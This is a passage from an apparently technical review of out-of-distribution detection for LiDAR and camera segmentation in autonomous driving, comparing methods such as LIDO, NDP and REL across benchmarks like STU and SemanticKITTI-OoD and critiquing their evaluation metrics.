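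The prototype loss is the most likely cause. On SemanticKITTI-OoD, it alone lowered mean IoU from 64.8% to 60.7%, and adding the other two losses raised it only to 61.2%. A single prototype may suit a class like "car" better than one like "construction vehicle", which includes both excavators and cranes. But using more prototypes may not help, since Li and Dong tried several per class on their indoor scans and found no significant improvement.

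On STU, LIDO's average of 35.1% is close to the standard network's 36.7%, but the scores for individual classes differ widely. The score for trucks rises from 2% to 53% and for people from 50% to 68%, while the scores for poles and traffic signs both fall from 46% to 12%. These figures come from one sequence, so a few objects could account for much of the change.

### Running cost

LIDO's clearest advantage over the ensemble is speed. Mosco and colleagues timed the methods on nuScenes scans with a data-centre graphics card:

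| Method | Time per scan | Memory | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 38 ms | 0.6 GB | 21.7 million |
| One Mask4Former-3D | 168 ms | 1.8 GB | 39.6 million |
| Ensemble of three, in parallel | 287 ms | 5.7 GB | 118.8 million |
| Ensemble of three, in turn | 861 ms | 1.9 GB | 118.8 million |

On STU's denser scans, LIDO takes 90 ms, just under the 100 ms between scans. The computer in a car would probably be slower than this card and would have other tasks to run.

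Part of LIDO's speed advantage comes from the backbone, since even a single Mask4Former-3D takes more than four times as long as LIDO. Three networks of LIDO's size, run one after another, would take roughly 115 ms on a nuScenes scan. An ensemble of small networks would be a fairer speed comparison, but Mosco and colleagues don't report the running time of such an ensemble.

### Do unknown objects land in empty space?

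A model of the known classes can be built without guessing what unknown objects might appear on the road. But it can detect those objects only if their features fall where those of known classes don't, and nothing in LIDO's training makes that happen. Training uses no unknown objects, so no loss can move their features towards the origin.

LIDO's ablation gives direct evidence that some unknown points land far from the origin. The length score is zero for any point whose squared length is 5 or more. Its FPR95 is 100%, which means that catching 95% of the unknown points requires lowering the threshold to zero. More than 5% of STU's unknown points must therefore lie as far from the origin as the loss pushes known classes to be.

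Training may encourage a network to ignore features that distinguish unknown objects from known ones. To label cars of every shape and size correctly, a network learns to disregard whatever distinguishes one car from another. It may also disregard what distinguishes a sofa from a car if it doesn't need that difference to tell the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues at New York University (2025) demonstrated the problem with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unknown gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

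They also measured how well any score based on features could do. Using networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unknown images. It still made many errors on the harder sets of unknown images, even though it had been trained on unknown examples that no real detector would have. In a second experiment, keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given set of unknown images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

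The same test would be easy to run on LiDAR by training a linear classifier on labelled LIDO features from some STU sequences and checking whether it separates known from unknown points in others. If it did, the features would contain the necessary information, and a better score might extract it. If it failed, the features would probably have to change, which may require training with some form of outlier.

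Training with invented outliers currently gives much better results on STU. The neural distribution prior of Li and colleagues has an AP of 61.3% on the test set, about four times LIDO's. The invented outliers may not explain the whole gap, because the two networks also differ in design and LIDO was trained without scans from a sensor like STU's.

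## What do the benchmarks count as unknown, and can their results be compared?

The neural distribution prior (NDP) has similar APs on the two benchmarks, 61.3% on STU's test scans and 70.1% on SemanticKITTI, but MaxLogit has an AP of only 0.95% on STU and 53.9% on SemanticKITTI. The unknown objects in STU are chairs and ladders on the road, whereas those in SemanticKITTI are billboards and bins beside it.

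Benchmark designers obtain unknown objects by leaving out classes, searching old recordings for rare objects, inserting objects by computer, or recording real objects on real roads. The table groups the main datasets by these methods, with sizes from Nekrasov and colleagues and Mosco and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Sensor | Source of unknown objects | Test scans or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, "other" classes | LiDAR, 64 beams | Left-out classes | 4,071 |
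| BDD-Anomaly | Camera | Left-out classes | 810 |
| CODA (KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE parts) | Camera and LiDAR, 32 to 64 beams | Rare objects in old recordings | 1,500 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Camera | Inserted in photographs | 1,000 |
| StreetHazards | Camera | Inserted in a simulation | 1,500 |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | LiDAR, 64 beams | Inserted in real scans | 4,071 |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD | LiDAR, 40 beams | Inserted in real scans | 500 |
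| nuScenes-OoD | LiDAR, 32 beams | Inserted in real scans | 6,019 |
| Lost and Found | Stereo camera | Staged on roads | 1,068 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle21 | Camera | Staged on roads | 382 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly21 | Camera | Photographs from the web | 100 |
| STU | LiDAR, 128 beams, and eight cameras | Staged, a few found | 8,022 |

### Classes left out of training

The easiest way to get labelled unknown objects is to drop a class from an existing dataset, which requires no new recordings. For example, researchers train a network on SemanticKITTI without the label "other vehicle" and check whether those points get high anomaly scores in the validation scans. This tests whether a system notices a category its developers left off the class list.

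Although the labels are removed, the objects stay in the training scans as void points, so a method that trains on void points may use the test classes as its examples of the unknown.

An "AP on SemanticKITTI" can also refer to several different tests. REAL, APF, LiON and DOSS treated "other vehicle" as unknown, REL and NDP treated "other structure" and "other object" as unknown, and Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner used the dataset's outlier class. MaxLogit had an AP of 7.6% in Li and Dong's test with "other vehicle" and 53.9% in a test with "other structure" and "other object". The tests also used different networks, so the choice of class may not explain the whole gap.

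Two tables in the literature mix results from these tests. In the paper on relative energy, Li and colleagues list APs of 20.1% for REAL, 36.1% for APF and 44.7% for LiON beside 67.3% for their own method. The NDP paper has the same three rows beside 70.1% for NDP. The three older methods had these APs with "other vehicle" as the unknown class, so the rows almost certainly come from that test. Both tables show that the older methods use a different network, Cylinder3D, but not that the unknown class differs. NDP's lead of 25 points over LiON is therefore not a meaningful comparison. Its lead of 8.4 points over UEM, a camera method that Li and colleagues ran on the same network and classes, is more informative.

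### Rare objects in old recordings

CODA is a collection of unusual objects from the validation sets of driving datasets. Mosco and colleagues count 399 objects in its 309 KITTI scans, 1,125 in its 134 nuScenes scans and 4,413 in its 1,057 ONCE scans. Nobody staged these objects, so CODA tests how a system handles less common objects in ordinary traffic.

Ordinary objects are likely to appear in the training scans too. Nekrasov and colleagues, who give traffic cones and barriers as examples, consider this overlap acceptable for open-set segmentation but not for anomaly segmentation, where the network should never have encountered the object. A network trained on nuScenes may have "traffic cone" as one of its classes. If it labels a cone correctly and gives it a low OOD score, the benchmark counts the cone as a miss.

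The nuScenes part has more than eight such objects per scan, presumably because cones and barriers stand in rows. CODA also provides only bounding boxes, and a box around a cone can include some of the road beneath it, so computing the usual point-level measures would require new labels.

### Objects inserted by computer

Inserting objects lets a benchmark designer create as many examples as needed, with exact labels and without endangering anyone. Fishyscapes Static adds objects to street photographs from Cityscapes, and StreetHazards puts 3D models into simulated towns. Nekrasov and colleagues criticise Fishyscapes Static for modelling the sensor unrealistically and StreetHazards for the sizes of its objects. A detector trained on pasted objects may also do well on Fishyscapes Static because it recognises signs of pasting.

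In 2026, Mosco and colleagues built three LiDAR datasets that combine real scans with synthetic objects. The objects come from ModelNet, a library of 3D models, and fall into 29 categories, including bathtubs, pianos and toilets. The researchers left out cars and people because these overlap with known classes, and guitars and aeroplanes because those seemed unsuitable for a road. They randomly shrank some models and placed every object within 50 m of the sensor.

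About 40% of the scans in the "single" versions contain an object. In the "multi" versions, about 60% do, with an average of two objects each. The multi versions of the other two datasets add sidewalks and parking areas, but SemanticPOSS's does not because the dataset has only one "ground" class.

In these tests, the detector trains on other scans from the same dataset, so the sensor doesn't change between training and testing. The three datasets therefore test semantic shift fairly cleanly. They also keep all the labels for known classes, so researchers can measure detection and ordinary segmentation on the same scans. Most STU sequences, by contrast, label points only as known, unknown or ignored.

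Mosco and colleagues filtered the models to avoid objects that occur in real LiDAR datasets, but the filter probably let some through. Nekrasov and colleagues' examples of SemanticKITTI's "other object" category include a small table and a potted plant. Tables and flower pots are also among the inserted objects, and make up 131 of the 1,634 objects (8%) in the single version of SemanticKITTI-OoD, according to the supplement by Mosco and colleagues. Some of those objects may resemble void points from training.

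A leak can also come from the detector's own training data. LiON trains on objects from ShapeNet, which also contains household objects such as chairs and sofas. If LiON were tested on these datasets, it would already have trained on objects very similar to the test objects, so a good score would not show that it can detect anything else.

The three datasets differ in the number of beams and in how much the inserted objects stand out. The objects' intensity makes them fairly conspicuous in SemanticKITTI-OoD, but they are harder to tell from the background in the other two, whose scans have low average intensity.

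AP also depends on how many objects the designer inserts. The two versions of SemanticPOSS-OoD show this well because they use the same 500 scans and the same surface, with 196 objects in one and 586 in the other:

| Detector | AUROC, single / multi | FPR95, single / multi | AP, single / multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.5% / 90.8% | 45.1% / 44.7% | 4.0% / 5.9% |
| Ensemble of MinkowskiNet | 89.8% / 91.2% | 45.9% / 46.3% | 2.5% / 4.9% |

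The ensemble's AP nearly doubles, but its AUROC and FPR95 hardly change. So APs from different benchmarks can differ by a factor of two even if the detectors separate known from unknown points equally well.

### Objects on real roads

Lost and Found, an early camera benchmark, consists of photographs of objects that its designers placed on streets. Fishyscapes reuses 275 of these images in one of its tests. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one part with staged obstacles on roads and another with photographs from the web. All of these images show objects that were actually in front of the camera, so they contain no traces of pasting.

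Such recordings are rare for LiDAR. The SOD dataset has small staged obstacles, but its sensor has only 16 beams. TOR4D and Rare4D contain real road scenes with LiDAR, but the companies that own them haven't released them. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded STU to fill this gap.

STU has 70 sequences with unknown objects, of which 68 were staged and two come from ordinary traffic. One of those two may be the source of the paper's example of a bucket on a highway. Nekrasov and colleagues assigned 19 sequences (1,960 scans) to validation and 51 (8,022 scans) to testing. At ten scans per second, the test set lasts about 13 minutes. Two more sequences contain no unknown objects, one for training and one for measuring accuracy on known classes.

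Three annotators worked on the labels for several months. A network trained on SemanticKITTI produced a first draft, which an annotator corrected for about four hours per scene and refined for another two. The annotators then checked each other's work. Anyone can download the validation labels, but the test labels are private, and researchers have to submit their predictions.

The labels cover everything the sensor captures, including unknown objects up to 150 m away. The evaluation only includes objects with at least five points, and it stops at 50 m because SemanticKITTI's labels do. It also ignores unlabelled points, so flagging a bin, a lamp or a parking meter doesn't affect a detector's score, even though a car would still have to deal with the alarm.

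Nekrasov and colleagues also looked at the output of their own baseline detectors to find known objects that the annotators had missed. This probably improved the labels. It may also have helped the baselines a little, since someone could mark their doubtful false alarms as unlabelled, and nobody did this for later detectors.

Designers of staged scenes choose the objects, so they can limit overlap with the training data, but the distinction between known and unknown objects is still slightly unclear. For example, STU includes indoor garbage bins as unknown objects, although Nekrasov and colleagues tried to avoid the "other object" category, which typically includes street garbage bins.

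Staging also affects which objects the benchmark contains. Tyre parts and other pieces of vehicles are the largest group in the Michigan debris crashes, but the list of staged objects in the STU supplement includes none. It does include balloons, pillows and hats, although the paper defines anomalies as objects that may endanger the vehicle. STU therefore tests whether a detector can find unfamiliar objects on a road, but not whether it can find those most likely to cause a crash.

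### From points to objects

STU's evaluation also counts whole objects, with the same 50% IoU rule and the same TP, FP and FN as in panoptic quality. Its object-level measures combine three quantities:

$$\text{segmentation quality (SQ)} = \frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \mathrm{IoU}}{TP}, \qquad \text{recognition quality (RQ)} = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12 FP + \tfrac12 FN}$$

$$\text{recall quality} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

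Panoptic quality (PQ) is segmentation quality (SQ) × recognition quality (RQ), and unknown quality (UQ) is SQ × recall quality. SQ measures how well the outlines fit, but only for matched objects, so it cannot fall below 50%. RQ falls when the detector misses objects or invents them, but recall quality, and therefore UQ, is not affected by invented objects.

The published results do not include object precision, but it follows from recall and recognition quality. Suppose there are N real objects and the detector reports M. The denominator of the recognition quality is then half of M + N. Writing R for recall quality, this gives

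$$\frac{M}{N} = \frac{2R}{\mathrm{RQ}} - 1, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{R}{M/N}$$

On the test set, NDP has an R of 25.58% and an RQ of 31.26%. For every 100 real objects, it predicts about 64, of which 26 match real ones, so its precision is 40%. MaxLogit has an R of 26.14% and an RQ of 2.13%. It predicts about 2,350 objects for every 100 real ones, and 26 of them match, so its precision is 1.1%.

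The calculation assumes that both measures come from the same set of predictions. This seems safe, because the published PQ and UQ match the two products above, up to rounding, with the same segmentation quality in both. Such a match would be unlikely if the evaluation had used different predictions or averaged separate results for each sequence.

| STU test set | Recall quality | SQ | RQ | PQ | UQ | Precision (calculated) |
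|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.3% | 86.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 16.8% | 84.5% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| MaxLogit | 26.1% | 83.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 21.7% | 1.1% |
| REL | 34.0% | 83.4% | 11.6% | 9.7% | 28.3% | 7.0% |
| NDP | 25.6% | 79.9% | 31.3% | 25.0% | 20.4% | 40.2% |

Monte Carlo dropout has the best segmentation quality but finds only one object in 44. MaxLogit has a higher unknown quality than NDP but reports 37 times as many objects. Nekrasov and colleagues report unknown quality because open-set work uses it, but they argue that a road-hazard detector should also minimize false reports. PQ is the better summary for that purpose.

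REL finds the most objects, a third of them, but more than nine in ten of its detections are false. Its PQ is only 0.9 points above the ensemble's. NDP has lower recall than REL but nearly six times its precision.

A "false" object in this count may still lie on a real one. If a detector reports only the backrest of a sofa, and the backrest has less than half of the sofa's points, the evaluation counts one false object and one missed object. This is likely with small objects. If a shoe has five points and the detector flags three of them plus one point of the road, the overlap is three points out of six. That is an IoU of exactly 50%, and a match requires more than 50%. In the NDP paper, Li and colleagues name inexact boundaries as a remaining weakness of their method. The share of NDP's reports that touch an unknown object could therefore be well above 40%, and the share of unknown objects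 it at least partly detects could be well above 26%.

### Four results on the STU test set

The table compares the deep ensemble with three newer methods and lists the training data for each. Panoptic-CUDAL consists of labelled scans from the same vehicle setup as STU.

| Method | Labelled scans for training | Auxiliary outliers | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | SemanticKITTI, Panoptic-CUDAL, one STU sequence | None | 58.1% | 5.17% |
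| REL | SemanticKITTI, Panoptic-CUDAL, one STU sequence | Lifted road | 21.7% | 10.17% |
| LIDO | SemanticKITTI | None | 34.3% | 14.99% |
| NDP | SemanticKITTI, Panoptic-CUDAL, probably one STU sequence | Lifted road, void points | 3.3% | 61.31% |

NDP ranks first on both AP and FPR95. LIDO ranks above REL on AP but below it on FPR95, where lower is better.

The NDP paper claims an AP "more than 10×" the previous best. This is true relative to the ensemble, whose AP is about a twelfth of NDP's. But REL, which came from the same research group a few months earlier, had already reached 10.17%, about a sixth of NDP's AP. The NDP paper cites REL as related work but leaves it out of its tables. On the validation set, the paper claims a 995% improvement, which fits a comparison with UEM's AP of 6.78%. Li and colleagues had published that result in the row above REL's 10.68%. NDP's 74.24% is seven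 times REL's result.

The comparison with LIDO is less even, because LIDO had no scans from STU's sensor in training. Li and colleagues started both REL and NDP from a network already trained on Panoptic-CUDAL, then trained REL further with STU's sequence of ordinary traffic. For NDP they mention further training on "the downstream datasets", which for STU most likely means the same sequence. That sequence comes from streets much like those in the test, so a network trained on it should raise fewer false alarms there. The extra scans do help with known classes, but none of the four papers measures their effect on AP.

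The type of network probably explains little of the gap. Li and colleagues also ran NDP on MinkUNet, a light network from the same family as LIDO's MinkowskiNet. With it, NDP had an AP of 70.3%, apparently on the validation set, where LIDO has 27.5%. The main possible explanations left are the extra scans and the auxiliary outliers. REL used both and has a lower AP than LIDO, so even together they don't guarantee a good result. Training LIDO with the extra scans, or NDP without them, would show how much the scans matter.

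The ranking of methods can also change with the benchmark. LIDO's AP is far above RbA's on STU's test set (15.0% against 0.8%) but well below it in DriveOSS. Both datasets contain real objects and real scans, so synthetic data alone doesn't explain the reversal.

### Scores that fall between validation and test

Most detectors do worse on STU's test set than on its validation set, some by much more than others.

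| Method | AP, validation / test | Recall quality, validation / test |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.9% / 5.2% | 17.7% / 16.8% |
| MaxLogit | 2.0% / 1.0% | 26.6% / 26.1% |
| REL | 10.7% / 10.2% | 49.3% / 34.0% |
| LIDO | 27.5% / 15.0% | 31.9% / not reported |
| NDP | 74.2% / 61.3% | 50.5% / 25.6% |

One possible reason is that researchers try several settings on the validation scans and keep the best. Mosco and colleagues chose LIDO's length threshold this way. For NDP, Li and colleagues tried four targets for the soft-label loss (APs from 68.0% to 74.2%) and three sizes for the learned table (APs from 70.1% to 74.2%), and they report the best combination. With only 19 sequences, part of that advantage may be luck that doesn't carry over to new scenes.

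This can't be the whole explanation, because MaxLogit has no such settings and its AP also halves. The test scans are probably harder in some way or contain a smaller share of unknown points. But MaxLogit finds the same share of objects in both sets, while NDP finds half as many in the test set as in the validation set. NDP groups points into objects with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm whose result depends on the distance and number of neighbours that the user sets. This step may have suited the validation scans better.

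Test results are more trustworthy than validation results because the test labels are private, so nobody outside the benchmark can tune on them directly. For the same reason, one paper's validation AP shouldn't be compared with another's test AP.

### A threshold that depends on the answers

An FPR95 of 3.3% means that the detector wrongly flags 3.3% of the known points at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points. Finding that threshold requires the test labels. A car on the road has no labels, so its developers have to fix the threshold in advance, and the false alarm rate may then differ from 3.3%.

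FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown points. When unknown points become harder to detect, FPR95 therefore rises, whereas a car that keeps its threshold fixed misses more of them. Suppose the scores of known points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unknown points have mean 2 and the same spread. A threshold of 0.36 catches 95% of the unknown points and flags 36% of the known ones. Now suppose the car enters an area where unknown objects are farther away and their mean score drops to 1.5. With the same threshold, the detector catches only 87% of the unknown points and still flags 36% of the known ones. A researcher who computes FPR95 for the new area lowers the threshold to −0.14 to keep recall at 95%, and reports a false alarm rate of 56%.

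Something like this seems to happen in STU. Between the validation and test sets, FPR95 rises from 1.4% to 3.3% for NDP, from 9.6% to 21.7% for REL and from 37.3% to 58.1% for the ensemble. LIDO's stays almost the same, at 34.9% and 34.3%. With thresholds chosen on the validation scans, the first three detectors would have missed more than 5% of the unknown points in the test scans, raised more false alarms, or both, but the published figures don't show which.

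AUROC and AP summarize performance across all thresholds, so they don't show how a detector performs at the single threshold it would use in practice. The object-level measures come closer, because a program has to flag points as unknown before it can group them into objects. REL has a natural threshold at a relative energy of zero, where "known" and "unknown" are equally likely. The NDP paper doesn't state the threshold it used to form objects. The two methods' thresholds may therefore differ, and a stricter one could explain part of NDP's higher precision and part of its lower recall compared with REL.

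Developers can set a threshold without the test labels in two ways. They can use separate scans that contain unknown objects, as Yan and colleagues did for DriveOSS, but how well the threshold works then depends on how closely those objects resemble the ones the car will meet. Or they can use ordinary drives and allow a fixed rate of false alarms, such as one in every thousand known points. This second method needs no unknown objects, and recordings of ordinary traffic are plentiful. However, it doesn't guarantee any level of recall, so developers would have to measure recall on staged objects without changing the threshold.

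## Which failures recur in camera and LiDAR work, and what reduces them?

Camera and LiDAR detectors share five failures. They confidently label unknown objects as known classes, raise false alarms along the borders of ordinary objects, miss small or distant objects, perform worse in new places, and flag harmless clutter such as rubbish bins. Lowering the threshold for flagging an object as unknown reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a useful remedy has to change the scores or how the car uses them.

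### A chair labelled as a vehicle

Nekrasov and colleagues' network labelled a chair "other vehicle", and in the neural distribution prior (NDP) paper by Li and colleagues, a closed-set network labelled an armchair "road". The point-level measures do not distinguish between these mistakes, although their consequences for a planner are very different. The car would stop for the "other vehicle" or go round it, even if it might wrongly expect the chair to move, but the armchair labelled "road" would look like free space.

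The causes probably differ too. The first label may have arisen because the chair's shape resembled part of a vehicle, and the second because the surrounding asphalt influenced the prediction more than the armchair's shape did.

Networks that combine camera and LiDAR data can still make confident mistakes. In *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated camera images and LiDAR scans together, then tested it on simulated streets with unknown objects. The network's FPR95 was 98.8%, and its AUROC of 57% was not much better than guessing. The researchers attribute these results to overconfidence.

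The results from STU's front camera are harder to interpret. The four camera detectors that Nekrasov and colleagues tried have AUROCs of 87% to 91%, but to catch 95% of the unknown points they also flag 62% to 78% of the known ones. Labelling differences, such as parking lots that the camera networks never learned, are unlikely to explain so many false alarms, so some unknown points must get lower anomaly scores than ordinary road or buildings. The network may have mistaken some unknown objects for something known, or the camera and LiDAR may have been slightly misaligned, so that LiDAR points on an object's edge received the score of a road pixel beside it.

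Training with synthetic outliers is the best-supported remedy, lowering FPR95 from 98.8% to 25.9% on the simulated streets. NDP, which is also trained this way, has by far the lowest FPR95 on STU's real objects and gives the armchair in Li and colleagues' example a high score. However, it outlines only a quarter of STU's test objects well enough.

### Borders and curved surfaces

Where a road meets a sidewalk, the area around a point contains both, so the network's logits for the two classes may be almost equal. In the earlier example with three classes, a typical known point had an entropy of 0.02 and a free energy of −8.0, while a point with flat logits had 1.09 and −2.1. If a point on the kerb has logits of 6 for "road", 6 for "sidewalk" and 0 for "car", its entropy is 0.70, about two thirds of the way from the known point to the flat one. Its free energy is −6.7, less than a quarter of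 the way. Entropy is therefore much more likely than free energy to raise a false alarm on a kerb.

Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On STU's validation scans, NDP's AP is 27.9% with entropy as its base score, 66.5% with energy and 74.2% with extended energy. But Li and colleagues don't count false alarms at borders separately, so other differences between the scores may contribute to the gaps in AP.

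A sparse scan may not record enough of a curved surface, such as a rounded car body or a tree, to identify the curve. The surface's direction changes from one point to the next, whereas a few points are enough to show the direction of a wall.

Li and colleagues report that all the methods they compared, including their own relative energy learning (REL), have difficulty at object borders and on strongly curved surfaces. They base this on example scans rather than a count of errors. MaxLogit and RbA also gave patchy results on partly hidden objects.

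NDP ranks points far better than REL, but its outlines are looser. In published results on STU's validation scans, the objects each method finds have an average IoU of 74.1% for NDP and 78.9% for REL. The two methods find almost the same share of the objects, 51% for NDP and 49% for REL.

Li and colleagues point out that training includes no real unknown objects from which the network could learn where such objects end. NDP's invented objects may make this worse, because they are mounds whose lowest points barely rise above the road but are still labeled "unknown". REL's invented objects start well above the road, so their border is clearer.

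Camera methods have a similar problem with outlines. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* proposes the most direct remedy, combining pixel scores with outlines from SAM, but this requires an image sharp enough to outline the object.

A simpler remedy is to ignore flagged points next to a border, but this can erase small objects, because most of their points lie next to one. Removing the outermost row of points on every side leaves 64 of the 100 points on an object ten points wide and high. It leaves 9 of 25 on an object five points wide and high, too few for an IoU above 50%, and only one point on an object three points wide and high.

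### Too few points to recognise

Camera benchmarks leave out the hardest small objects. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, SegmentMeIfYouCan excludes objects with fewer than 50 pixels, while STU's minimum is five LiDAR points. The 30 cm box from the earlier example would shrink to 50 pixels in STU's narrow-angle camera at about 70 m, roughly three times the distance at which it would drop to five LiDAR points.

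The deep ensemble does far better on large objects than on small ones in LiDAR data. Nekrasov and colleagues note that it does about as well as camera methods on some sequences with large objects.

Every method tested fails at long range, with none exceeding 0.03% AP between 40 and 50 m. These scores may be no better than chance, because unknown points are probably an even smaller share of the scan at that distance.

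A better score alone does not seem to help at long range. LIDO, Mosco and colleagues' detector, far outperforms the ensemble between 10 and 20 m, but not beyond 40 m. This suggests that the main problem is a lack of measurements. Of the general remedies, a camera or earlier scans could supply more measurements. NDP might also do better than LIDO at long range, but its published results are not split by distance.

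### New streets and new objects

Li and colleagues explain in their review of 3D applications that semantic shift (new kinds of objects) and covariate shift (new settings) both change the sensor data. A strange measurement is therefore not enough to tell whether the object or the setting is new.

Mask4Former-3D, for example, has a panoptic quality of 51 for tree trunks on SemanticKITTI. When trained on SemanticKITTI alone, it scores 0 for trunks on STU, and the additional training scans raise this only to 29. Li and colleagues report that MaxLogit and RbA also flag trunks as unknown in example scans from wooded roads. NDP avoids these false alarms even though it still segments trunks poorly, with a panoptic quality of 31.

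The image experiments in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* showed that camera detectors have the same problem. The parking-lot false alarms in STU's camera test are slightly different, because they come from a change in the class list as well as a change of place.

LIDO's results come close to separating the effect of new objects from the effect of new streets and a new sensor. Mosco and colleagues trained it on SemanticKITTI, then tested it on other SemanticKITTI scans with inserted objects, where only the objects were new, and on STU, where the streets and sensor were also new.

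| LIDO trained on SemanticKITTI | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sensor, inserted objects (at most one per scan) | 93.4% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| STU test set, real objects | 93.7% | 34.3% | 15.0% |

The new streets and sensor seem to have made little difference. Mosco and colleagues credit LIDO's class features with reducing the effect of the domain shift. But the tests also use different objects, and those in STU may be easier to detect, which would hide any harm from the new setting. FPR95 can also hide such harm, because it would not change if a new street raised every point's score equally.

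A cleaner test would use the same inserted objects in both settings and keep the threshold fixed:

| | Familiar streets and sensor | New streets and sensor |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown objects | Ordinary SemanticKITTI scans | STU's ordinary validation sequence |
| The same inserted objects | SemanticKITTI with objects | STU's ordinary sequence with objects |

The upper row would measure the effect of domain shift on false alarms. If the threshold flagged 0.1% of known points on familiar streets and 0.6% on new ones, the change of setting would add 500 false alarms to a scan with 100,000 known points. The lower row would show whether the detector misses more of the same objects on the new streets. Mosco and colleagues' program for inserting objects could be adapted to STU's 128 beams.

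A simulator makes the separation even easier because it can render the same street with and without an object, in sun and in rain. Liu and colleagues' simulated dataset, CARLA-OOD, varies both scenes and weather, but their main results combine all conditions into one number per method.

Training on labelled scans from the new setting is the best-supported remedy for domain shift, although the evidence from STU covers only known classes. Resetting the threshold using an ordinary drive in the new setting takes less work, but a higher threshold also misses more unknown objects.

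### Rubbish bins at the kerb

A rubbish bin is outside SemanticKITTI's 19 classes, so a high OOD score on it is correct in one sense. In the REL paper, Li and colleagues count detecting such unlabelled objects as a success, though they acknowledge that these objects are unlikely to endanger the vehicle. Li and colleagues' NDP paper also presents high scores on roadside bins as correct, and NDP's soft-label loss even trains the model to produce such scores.

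STU's evaluation ignores such alarms. About 63% of the points in the dataset are neither known nor unknown. If a detector flagged 1% of these, it would add about 630 false alarms to a scan of 100,000 points, more than ten times the number of points on a typical unknown object, and its published scores would not change. Many of the ignored points are probably doubtful rather than clutter, but the scores don't measure how often a car would brake for clutter such as a bin.

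In STU's camera test, an alarm on the back of a traffic sign counts as an error, even though the backs of signs were unlabelled in the camera networks' training data. The benchmark's class list determines whether such an alarm counts as right, wrong or neither.

One possible remedy is to give the clutter its own class. Nekrasov and colleagues' void classifier did this, but its panoptic quality for the extra class was only 6 on SemanticKITTI and 0.07 on STU. Billboards, bins and flower pots have little in common, so a network can hardly learn them as one class. Separate classes for the most common items might work better, although the list would never be complete.

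A more promising approach is to take location into account, as DriveOSS does by ignoring permanent fixtures away from the road. A detector could react only to flagged objects on the road, but the segmentation may be too poor for that. On STU's ordinary validation sequence, NDP's panoptic quality is 40 for road and 12 for sidewalk, so it would often misplace the border between them.

The planner could instead use the car's intended path, keeping a safe distance from any flagged group of points inside the path and only tracking groups beside it. A bin one metre outside the path would cause no braking unless it began to roll. This filter needs no class labels, but it depends on accurate tracking and could react late to something that moves suddenly. STU's standard measures could not show the filter's main benefit because they exclude the bins.

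### Adding a camera

A camera supplies colour, texture and many more measurements of a distant object, so it could help with small objects and with confident wrong labels. Liu and colleagues built a fused detector as follows:

1. One network computes a map of features from the camera image, and another computes a map of the same height and width from the LiDAR scan.
2. The program joins the two lists of features at each position.
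3. A small network assigns labels from the joined features, and MaxLogit provides the OOD score.
4. During training, the program copies the joined features and swaps N randomly chosen numbers in the camera part with N in the LiDAR part.
5. A loss trains the network to spread its prediction evenly over the known classes for these altered copies.

Step 4 is called Feature Mixing. Suppose a position has camera features (0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 0.9) and LiDAR features (2.0, 0.3, 1.1, 0.4). If N is 1 and the program picks the second camera feature and the fourth LiDAR feature to swap, the copies become (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.9) and (2.0, 0.3, 1.1, 1.5). This creates an artificial outlier without anyone having to insert an object into both a photograph and a scan.

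Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the altered features F′ can be from the original features F:

$$\lVert F' - F \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2N}\,\delta$$

Here δ is the largest difference between any camera feature and any LiDAR feature at that position. Swapping changes 2N numbers, each by at most δ, which gives the bound. In the example, the features move by 1.6, within the bound of 2.7. A second theorem states that the altered features lie where known features are unlikely. Neither theorem shows that the features of real unknown objects lie in the same region.

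The table gives FPR95 and AP for different ways of training the fused network. (NP-Mix is an older way to mix features, and A2D trains the camera and LiDAR parts to disagree in a controlled way.)

| Training | SemanticKITTI, FPR95 / AP | nuScenes, FPR95 / AP | CARLA-OOD, FPR95 / AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invented outliers | 53.4% / 46.0% | 47.6% / 26.4% | 98.8% / 20.6% |
| A2D | 49.0% / 55.4% | 44.3% / 23.6% | 98.0% / 22.5% |
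| NP-Mix | 48.6% / 56.9% | 41.7% / 28.5% | 41.8% / 29.7% |
| Feature Mixing | 38.1% / 58.7% | 40.5% / 38.8% | 25.9% / 33.4% |
| A2D and Feature Mixing | 31.8% / 62.0% | 32.9% / 29.4% | 26.0% / 37.3% |

Feature Mixing reduces false alarms on all three datasets and barely changes mean IoU on the known classes, which falls from 61.4% to 61.2% on SemanticKITTI and rises slightly on the other two. On nuScenes, adding A2D to Feature Mixing improves FPR95 but lowers AP by more than nine points, so the best combination depends on the threshold a developer wants to use.

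Every row in the table uses both the camera and the LiDAR, so the differences come from the training and do not show that a second sensor helps. A LiDAR-only row would have shown how much the camera contributes. Liu and colleagues also tried Feature Mixing on video alone, by splitting one list of features into halves and swapping numbers between them. FPR95 fell from 64.1% to 57.3%, so the technique does not need two sensors.

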